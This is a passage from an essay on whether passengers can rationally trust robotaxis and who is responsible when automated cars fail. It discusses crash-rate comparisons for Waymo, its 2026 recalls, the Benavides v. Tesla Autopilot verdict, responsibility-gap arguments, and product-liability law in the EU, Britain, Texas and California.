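Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the example of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, but to many people, holding it seems irrational. A passenger who knew nothing about robotaxis and simply felt sure that this one would stop would be in Norman's position. The objection doesn't apply to a passenger who knows the record, because the record is evidence that the process is reliable.

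Reliabilism faces a harder problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. Any single event belongs to many types of process. A car's stop at a particular sign is an instance of stopping at a stop sign, stopping at a sign in daylight, and stopping at a sign half hidden by a road crew's truck. The car may be extremely reliable at stop signs in general and poor at half-hidden ones. To apply its record to the next junction, the passenger has to decide which past approaches were similar enough to count.

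### What a run without misses proves

Suppose a car has approached n stop signs without missing one. If its true miss rate is p and the approaches are independent, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher, a run this good would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/n.

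| Approaches without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Misses this allows per million approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So 3,000 perfect approaches, which might sound like proof, are compatible with a thousand misses in a million.

A record of 3,000 approaches without a miss is compatible with very different kinds of car. One car might miss one approach in a thousand at random. Another might handle every ordinary approach but fail whenever a police officer is directing traffic, which in this example happens at one approach in a thousand. Both cars have the same 5% chance of completing 3,000 approaches without a miss. If the testers drove only where no officers were on duty, the second car would be certain to pass, and the resulting bound on its miss rate would not apply to approaches with officers.

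The approaches also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 approaches are 100 visits to each of 30 signs, and the software either always detects a given sign or always misses it. The record then contains only 30 independent trials, and the software could miss up to about 10% of all signs.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Self-driving cars crash on real roads, so researchers compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the first large peer-reviewed comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which reviews them, reports that over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human benchmarks. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

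The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo made another comparison using liability insurance claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the driving population as a whole. Compared with people driving the latest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

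The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Companies have had to report even trivial contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

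Waymo's own figures are the most recent and cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The company compares its crashes with police records from the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Comparison | Miles | Crashes or claims with injuries | Another measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | 80% fewer | 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
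| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 92% fewer | 88% fewer property-damage claims |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 81% fewer | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be, because the later totals include many of the earlier miles and all four depend on mileage that Waymo supplied. But the difference is too large for chance or any single adjustment to explain. Waymo's reported percentage implies about 3 serious crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. With so low a count, the true average could plausibly be as high as 9, which would still be an 85% reduction. Waymo also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. If people reported all of them, the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about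 74%.

Results vary more by city and type of crash. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but its figure counts only crashes with injuries and covers a longer period. Injuries in rear-end collisions fell by 48%, far less than in other types of crash.

The benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi drives better than a sober taxi driver, who may be the passenger's real alternative. Waymo says no public data exist for taxis or ride-hailing. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and it covers cities with little snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

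Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so human drivers at that rate would cause three or four deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the 3/n bound would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, which only matches the low end of the human range. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city driving.

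Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison could be accurate without supporting the belief that Waymo's cars handle a closed freeway lane.

### Closed lanes and a hidden officer

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped at a police officer's hand signal. Each appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

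The closed-lane recall followed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) recounts in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three cars entered lanes that road crews had marked off with cones. In another incident, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing all traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California's motor vehicle department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix.

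Waymo had already tried to fix a similar problem. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive at speed through freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone, or it may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second possibility resembles Waymo's account of the school-bus recall, in which the software prioritised the wrong consideration. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) dates the start of that update to 16 June, more than three months before the autumn incidents began.

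Twelve of the 13 earlier incidents happened on two days. The Washington Times (2026) lists one in Phoenix on 11 April, five there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay area on 18 May. Cars running the same software probably met the same closures and made the same mistake, so their approaches to those closures were far from independent. For the same reason, thousands of uneventful trips past one well-marked closure would be weak evidence of how the cars would handle the next one.

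The hand-signal recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A driver who knows why the officer is there also knows that the signal still applies when a truck passes between them. Many commercial cars already keep a stop sign in memory after it goes out of view, so memory might fix this fault too, even if the car doesn't understand what officers are for. But an officer, unlike a sign, can change the signal while hidden, so the car also needs to wait for a new signal. Waymo completed its update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

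### Whether trust requires understanding

These failures give some support to a common argument:

1. A car deserves trust only if people can expect it to act well in situations its record doesn't cover.
2. People can expect this only of a driver that understands what the rules of the road are for.
3. Nobody has shown that automated cars understand this.
4. So nobody yet has good reason to trust them.

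The simplest reply is that people who understand stop signs still run them, because they are drunk, tired, in a hurry or looking at a phone. Understanding a sign doesn't keep a driver's attention on the road. Among the large categories in Waymo's figures, its cars have the greatest advantage over people in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. The human benchmark predicts 404 such crashes with injuries, and Waymo had 15. Not all of these intersections have stop signs, and some of the difference may come from avoiding other drivers' mistakes. Still, cars that may not understand stop signs have a far better record at intersections, where the signs matter most, than people who understand them.

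This reply shows that understanding isn't enough for safe driving, but the argument's second premise is only that understanding is necessary in unfamiliar situations. Hogan gives a supporting example in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. When he first saw a police car weaving across all the lanes of a California freeway with its lights on, he had never heard of a "traffic break", the manoeuvre that police use to slow traffic. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind. The Waymo in a similar situation tried to get past.

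Hogan didn't understand the manoeuvre, though. He knew roughly what police lights mean, and he was cautious because he was confused. Engineers could give a car some of that caution by making it slow down and keep its distance whenever a scene is unlike anything in its training data. This would have worked behind the police car, but stopping is sometimes dangerous, for instance on a railway crossing. A driver who understands less has to rely on caution in place of judgement more often, and caution will more often be the wrong response.

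Rare cases matter more for a fleet than for an individual. Suppose 4,488 people each meet an unfamiliar road layout on the same day, and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading it. About 45 will misread it, and a day with more than 100 errors is almost impossible. Suppose instead that the drivers are 4,488 copies of one program, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every copy misread the layout. The expected number of errors is still about 45, but there is a 1% chance of 4,488 errors that day. An average crash rate doesn't distinguish the two cases. Human errors aren't fully independent, since a badly designed junction confuses many people, but people differ in habits and experience much more than copies of a program do.

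The same uniformity helps with repairs. Waymo updated its entire fleet after the hand-signal collision, whereas no one can correct every human driver who has misread an officer. But an inadequate repair also reaches the whole fleet at once, as the closed-lane incidents show.

The argument is therefore a good objection to trusting the car in every situation it might meet, but not to relying on it in the conditions its record covers, which is all that most passengers need. Understanding also wouldn't be enough for trust in Baier's sense, since a driver can know exactly what a stop sign is for and not care about the people crossing.

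### What can replace understanding

Limiting where a car drives is the most direct substitute, because it keeps the car in the conditions where it built its record. After an earlier recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. Withdrawing from freeways was a similar restriction. But such limits work best for conditions that people can identify in advance, such as a type of road or a forecast of heavy rain. New cones or an officer at a broken traffic light can appear on a street where the car has driven safely many times.

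For those cases the car needs calibrated uncertainty. Of the lanes it judges 1% likely to be closed, about 1% should be closed. Suppose driving into a closed lane is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The car should then stop whenever the probability of a closure exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. If it assigns a probability of 0.1% to lanes that are in fact closed 5% of the time, it will drive on when it should stop. Good calibration on familiar roads doesn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere, and glare worsened the calibration of a vision-language model that Mammen and colleagues tested. A car that recognises its uncertainty can ask a remote worker, but the worker can be wrong too, as one was about a school bus in Austin.

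Independent testers can study rare cases much more efficiently by staging them than by waiting for them in ordinary driving. If an officer directs traffic at one approach in a thousand, a car needs about 300,000 ordinary approaches to meet 300 officers. Testers could stage 300 such meetings on a closed course, some with a truck that hides the officer halfway through. If the car passed them all, testers could be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations was below 1%. They should vary the officer, the clothing and the light, since 300 repetitions of one scene would again amount to very few independent trials. This kind of testing only covers situations that someone has thought of in advance.

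Incident reports can reveal situations nobody thought of, but the American reporting system is a weak source for them. Companies must report crashes involving automated driving, but IIHS notes that they don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, and only Waymo publishes that figure for driverless operation. IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records and then discard about a quarter of the reported crashes, for reasons such as the automation not being engaged. IIHS president David Harkey said the system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

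Crash reports would also have missed the closed-lane incidents, which involved no collisions. A better system would record such near misses and how often the cars met each kind of situation, so that outsiders could calculate a failure rate for closed lanes or hand signals. Until regulators require those figures, people who rely on a robotaxi's record also have to trust the people at the company that supplies the mileage, who, unlike the car, know that others are counting on them.

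## Who is responsible when an automated car fails to stop

People usually know whom to blame when a driver runs a stop sign and hits someone. If the car was automated, those who might be blamed include the engineers who built the software, the managers who released it, a person in the driver's seat who was looking elsewhere, and a remote worker in another state. Few people would blame the car. Some philosophers have argued that in certain cases there is nobody to blame.

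### Control, knowledge and answering for one's reasons

Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deserve blame only for what they do voluntarily, and that force and ignorance can make an act involuntary. Philosophers still treat control and knowledge as the main conditions of moral responsibility. A driver whose brakes fail without warning can't control whether the car stops, and a driver at a junction where someone has stolen the sign doesn't know to stop. Ignorance is an excuse only if it isn't the person's own fault, so a driver who missed the sign while texting has no such excuse.

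John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made the control condition more precise in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their account, a person controls an action in the relevant sense if it comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. A driver who stops at a sign, but would have gone if an officer had waved her through, meets this condition, while a driver whose foot hits the brake during a seizure doesn't. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the person be able to recognise at least some moral reasons through this process, which excludes animals and very young children.

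Another idea is that responsible people can answer for their reasons. Angela Smith argues in "Responsibility as Answerability" (2015) that holding someone responsible for something means thinking they can, in principle, fairly be asked to justify it. If they can't justify it, they should admit fault.

A car that lacked reasons would fail all of these conditions. Its software would control the brakes only as a thermostat controls a boiler. It might have a state that represents a stop sign, but it wouldn't know that driving past the sign could kill someone or why that would matter. It would also have no justification to give. A vision-language model could output a sentence that resembled a justification, but the sentence might have little to do with why the car moved.

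Being able to act for a few reasons wouldn't do much to make the car morally responsible. A dog that fetches its lead because it wants a walk is acting for a reason, but we don't consider it morally responsible if it knocks over a lamp on the way.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

If the car can't be responsible, the obvious alternative is the people who built it or use it. Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that this doesn't always work for machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

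1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned from experience, so sometimes neither its makers nor its users can foresee or control it.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So for some of the harm that learning machines cause, there is nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

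Harm of this kind falls into what Matthias called a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

The first premise is too strict. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of a crash, but people blame him for the crash because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a company that releases a car knowing it can't predict everything the car will do has made a choice, and can be responsible for the results. But this reply works only if the earlier choice was a bad one. If the company tested the car thoroughly, limited where it drives and had good evidence that it crashes less than people do, releasing it may still have been the right decision, even if the car then hits someone in a way nobody could have anticipated.

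Such a case could be called an accident, like a crash caused by a tyre that bursts despite careful maintenance. It may not feel like one, because people would blame a human driver for doing the same thing. In "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016), John Danaher described a mismatch between people's desire to punish someone and the absence of anyone who deserves it. That desire could cause trouble for courts and companies, but it isn't evidence that somebody is guilty.

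Matthias's second premise is partly true of automated cars. Their makers can't predict every individual error, but they can often predict how many there will be. Suppose a company knows that its software misses one stop sign in a million and that its fleet passes a million signs a day. The company can't say which sign a car will miss tomorrow, but it can't call the next miss unforeseeable, because it can expect about one a day. If the misses are independent, the chance of a week without any is less than 0.1%.

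Matthias was also thinking mainly of machines that continue to learn while in use. Robotaxi companies generally test a fixed version of the software and then copy it to the fleet, which gives them more control, but they can still overlook a situation in testing. Waymo's school-bus fault plausibly created a responsibility gap at first, since the company probably didn't foresee that changing its cars' predictions would make them pass stopped buses. But its engineers found the cause within weeks, and after that Waymo could foresee further incidents. A responsibility gap may therefore close as evidence accumulates.

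The third premise is hard to dispute for present cars, but it leaves out another kind of agent. Christian List's "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021) compares AI systems with organisations such as companies, which can have aims and make decisions that don't belong to any one member. He suggests that sufficiently capable AI systems could be responsible in the way that companies can. The company that runs a car can explain a decision to a regulator and then reform its own procedures, which no car on the road can do. So the company as a whole may have known enough to be blamed even when no individual engineer did.

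### Human control without a hand on the wheel

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked how people could design systems so that such gaps don't arise. Their "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018) grew out of a debate about weapons that select their own targets, but they apply it to automated cars as well. They propose two conditions:

1. Tracking. The system's behaviour should respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
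2. Tracing. Someone should be able to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person should understand what the system can do, and should also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Control in this sense doesn't require anyone to supervise the car from moment to moment, so an empty robotaxi could be under meaningful control if its makers had designed it well. A person with a finger on an emergency button has little meaningful control if she doesn't know when to press it.

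Tracking also doesn't require the car to have reasons of its own. People want cars to stop where traffic crosses, and they put octagonal signs there, so a network that merely responds to octagons does a lot of what they want. If the network has learned to rely on junctions instead, it tracks people's reasons only on roads where junctions and stop signs go together. The difference between correlation and understanding matters for tracking because it affects how widely the car's behaviour will continue to fit people's reasons.

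However, people's reasons can conflict. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) distinguish reasons close to an action, such as a driver's intention to speed up now, from more distant ones, such as her plan to get home safely or the public's interest in safe roads. A car that responds perfectly to how the driver uses the pedals may still fail to respond to her other reasons.

Tracing raises a different problem, which is how much the person has to understand. If she must explain how the network recognises a sign, probably nobody qualifies for any modern driving system, but if she only has to know how often it fails and under what conditions, a good safety engineer could qualify.

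### The stop sign in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and adjusts the car's speed, but a driver has to supervise it constantly. McGee was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond the road. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

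The car had detected the stop sign. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) treats this as undisputed and states that the car also detected the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car gave no audible warning of any of them and never applied its emergency brakes. At the trial, lawyers for Angulo and for Benavides's estate repeatedly showed jurors video of the system identifying road paint for a stop sign, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025).

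The video shows Autopilot recognizing a stop sign without responding correctly. In 2019, the software could label the sign, but engineers hadn't yet connected that label to the brakes. Tesla first released a feature for stopping at stop signs the following year. McGee testified that he knew the car would not stop at signs. Tesla said the emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked vehicle like the Tahoe.

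McGee was also pressing the accelerator and had overridden Autopilot's cruise control, which was limited to 45 mph on that road. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. The only other alert was a visual one, when Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact. At 62 mph, the car travelled about 46 metres in that time, but it would have needed about 55 metres to stop even with immediate hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. If McGee had been looking up, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, or for about 11 seconds. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled emergency braking.

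### Three alleged defects

The plaintiffs didn't need to show that McGee was blameless. They argued that Autopilot's design was defective in three ways, which Tesla (2025) lists in its motion to overturn the verdict:

1. Drivers could use it on the wrong roads. Tesla's manual said that its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software also worked on two-lane county roads like this one. According to the plaintiffs' experts, General Motors already sold a system, Super Cruise, that drivers could not use outside its intended conditions.
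2. It didn't make drivers pay enough attention. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which turned off the steering feature. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, one of them on the final drive. He could restore the feature by pulling over, putting the car in park and then back into drive.
3. It didn't brake for the Tahoe or give a timely warning, even though it had detected it.

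The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla hadn't warned drivers adequately. Before the trial, the judge had dismissed their claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, according to *Benavides v. Tesla* by the defence law firm WSHB. The remaining claims concerned only faults that every car of the model shared.

The second alleged defect is much like a shortcut. The car judged whether a driver was paying attention by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. Attentive drivers usually do apply force to the wheel, but Marquette University Law School notes that owners exchanged tips for fooling the system, such as wedging an orange in the wheel. Pressure on the accelerator is also an imperfect sign of attention, since McGee was pressing it while looking at the floor. But a driver who presses it is normally watching the road and has a reason to go, so there is a good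 case for letting the pedal override the brakes.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car in 2019 would have stopped while the driver was accelerating, and that a manufacturer doesn't have to make a product foolproof. The plaintiffs' own experts gave this some support. They conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. One of them, the engineering professor Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

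These concessions weaken the claim that a different design would certainly have prevented the crash, but the law did not require that certainty. In letting the case go to a jury, the judge wrote that an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each was a substantial factor in bringing it about. McGee had also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, which made it plausible that the design had encouraged him to look away.

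### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation | $129 million |
| McGee's share (67%) | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
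| Tesla's total | $242.57 million |

McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share under this verdict, Reuters (2025) reported. He had already settled separately with the plaintiffs. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing from Tesla. In earlier cases, the victims had mostly been the drivers themselves. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, thought this difference might have had a lot to do with the size of the award. "The two victims, they didn't sign up," he said in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

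Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

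The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that the verdict penalises Tesla for having offered a safety feature at all. The plaintiffs claimed that a car with Autopilot needs driver monitoring and limits on where it can be used, but not that every car does. A company could therefore reduce its risk of liability by leaving out features like Autopilot. The brief also warns that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily and could cause a collision with the car behind.

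The warning about needless braking is a good reason for caution over the third alleged defect. It applies less to the first two, since neither restricting Autopilot to suitable roads nor monitoring drivers more closely would make the car brake needlessly. A feature can also understandably create new duties, because a car that steers itself gives its driver an opportunity to look away that an ordinary car doesn't.

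The punitive damages may be easier to reduce than the finding of liability is to overturn. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The trial judge compared the $200 million in punitive damages with the full $129 million in compensation, but the Chamber argues in its brief that only Tesla's $42.57 million share should count. The cap would then be $127.71 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked for the same cap if the court doesn't reverse the verdict entirely, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

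### Why the Tesla case leaves no gap

Matthias's argument doesn't apply to this crash, because the crash didn't depend on anything the machine had unpredictably learned. The recognition software worked, and people at Tesla had decided where drivers could use Autopilot, how strictly to monitor them and when the car should brake. They also had reason to foresee the danger. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better. Tesla's records also showed McGee's repeated strikeouts.

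McGee also meets the conditions of responsibility. He could have looked up and braked, he knew that stopping at signs was his job, and he answered for what he had done, telling the police, "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign." The jury's 67% is his legal share for dividing compensation, and it needn't match his moral blame. If two people each do something seriously wrong and someone dies as a result, neither is less to blame because the other also did wrong.

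The case shows a failure of meaningful human control. The car responded to the reason closest to the action, McGee's foot on the pedal, but not to his more distant aim of getting home without hitting anyone. Tracing responsibility to a person is easier in principle, since Tesla's engineers understood the system's limits, though McGee understood them only in part. Tracing also depends on records. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In its motion two months earlier, Tesla pointed out that the court had found no bad faith in its handling of evidence. Without the data, showing what the car had detected would have been much harder.

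### "No" from a worker in Michigan

The Austin incident of 12 January 2026 involved an empty robotaxi, so there was no driver to blame. At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The NTSB gives this sequence of events:

1. A Waymo car coming the other way stopped, before any other vehicle did.
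2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed.
5. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed in all, and there was no crash. The NTSB released this preliminary account in March 2026 and had not yet determined a probable cause.

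The Waymo at first behaved better than the human drivers. It stopped, and its software requested help with something it couldn't resolve alone. The worker who responded presumably knew what a school bus's signals mean but gave the wrong answer, and the NTSB's account doesn't explain why. The worker may have had a poor view, misread the question or pressed the wrong button, and each would affect how much blame the worker deserves.

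Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The remote worker could easily become one, because they only answered a factual question, and other people had decided what the car would do with the answer.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time, and the software had estimated a 90% chance that the bus's signals were active. In 100 such situations, the signals are active in 90, and workers wrongly answer "No" in 1.8 of them. The signals are off in the other 10, and workers correctly answer "No" in 9.8. So after a "No", there is still about a 16% chance that the signals are active (1.8 out of 11.6).

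If illegally passing a school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait unless the chance that passing is illegal is below about 1%. A "No" from a second worker would lower that chance to 0.4%, provided the two workers weren't relying on the same blurred picture. Whoever designed the procedure could have worked this out in advance, because remote workers were certain to make mistakes sometimes.

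For this reason, the Austin incident isn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense either. Responsibility is hard to assign because several people each had part of the knowledge and part of the control, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. The worker knew about school buses but perhaps not what the car would do next, while the designers knew what the car would do but weren't looking at the bus. Tracing would require someone at Waymo to understand the whole arrangement, including the workers' error rate, and to accept responsibility for it.

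The five human drivers are simpler cases. Each could have stopped, and someone could ask them why they didn't. Some might answer that they hadn't noticed the stop arms or that everyone else was going. Those would be poor excuses, but they would come from the person who had been driving. The drivers' conduct doesn't excuse Waymo, whose car had already stopped.

### Product defects and the new European rules

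The law can assign liability for such failures without deciding whether the machine understood anything. The jury in Miami never had to consider whether Autopilot grasped the meaning of a stop sign. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida sets out two tests for a defective design under Florida law. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in another foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

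Neither test refers to what goes on inside the product. A court would treat a car that missed a sign because it relied on a shortcut the same way as one with a badly designed brake pedal. Punitive damages, however, depend on the manufacturer's state of mind. In Florida, the plaintiff has to prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

The car's internal workings can still matter as evidence. Cummings thought the Tesla had malfunctioned, but she couldn't tell whether its emergency braking had failed independently or Autopilot had suppressed it, because the systems were so closely connected. Proving a reasonable alternative design could be even harder for an end-to-end network, since nobody can point to the line of code that should have been different. A plaintiff could instead propose changing something people controlled, such as by adding more training images of half-hidden signs or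 a second remote worker.

The European Union's new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, addresses this problem of proof. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by software updates under their control.

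Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or that it caused the harm, a claimant who shows that either is likely can benefit from a presumption, which the company can try to rebut. An expert in Cummings's position would therefore have an easier task. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made claims based on fault easier, but it announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

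The directive would also have divided the Benavides compensation differently. Under it, a manufacturer owes an injured person the same amount even if someone else, such as a driver, contributed to the harm. If a court had set the same compensation, Tesla would have owed all $129 million and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so the total would have been much smaller than the American total.

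### Britain, Texas and California

Britain has gone further by changing who is responsible for the driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company must then take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but still has duties such as having insurance and taking over when the car gives a valid alert. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

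Under a 2018 law in Britain, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, so an injured person doesn't have to prove a defect first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act adds investigators to find out what went wrong, not to assign blame. It also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify important safety information, which would help people trace a failure to its source.

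Autopilot as it was in 2019 wouldn't have qualified as self-driving under the Act, because McGee had to monitor it, so he would have remained legally responsible as the driver. But the Act prohibits marketing that is likely to make people think a car can drive itself when it hasn't been authorised to. Most of this scheme isn't yet in operation. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 and would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

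American states have mostly dealt with traffic offences one at a time. Since 2017, Texas traffic law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the operator, even when nobody is in the car. The Austin school-bus citations could therefore go to Waymo without anyone deciding whether the software, an engineer or the worker in Michigan had been driving.

California police used to have no way to ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to give a ticket to. A state law that took effect on 1 July 2026 lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The law also requires driverless cars to have a way for emergency workers to talk to a remote operator, and lets emergency officials direct companies to keep their cars out of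 an area.

Unlike a ticket, the notice carries no fine under the law, but the company has to report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permission to operate. Losing that permission would affect more cars than a human driver's losing a licence, because the company would have to take its whole driverless fleet off the state's roads.
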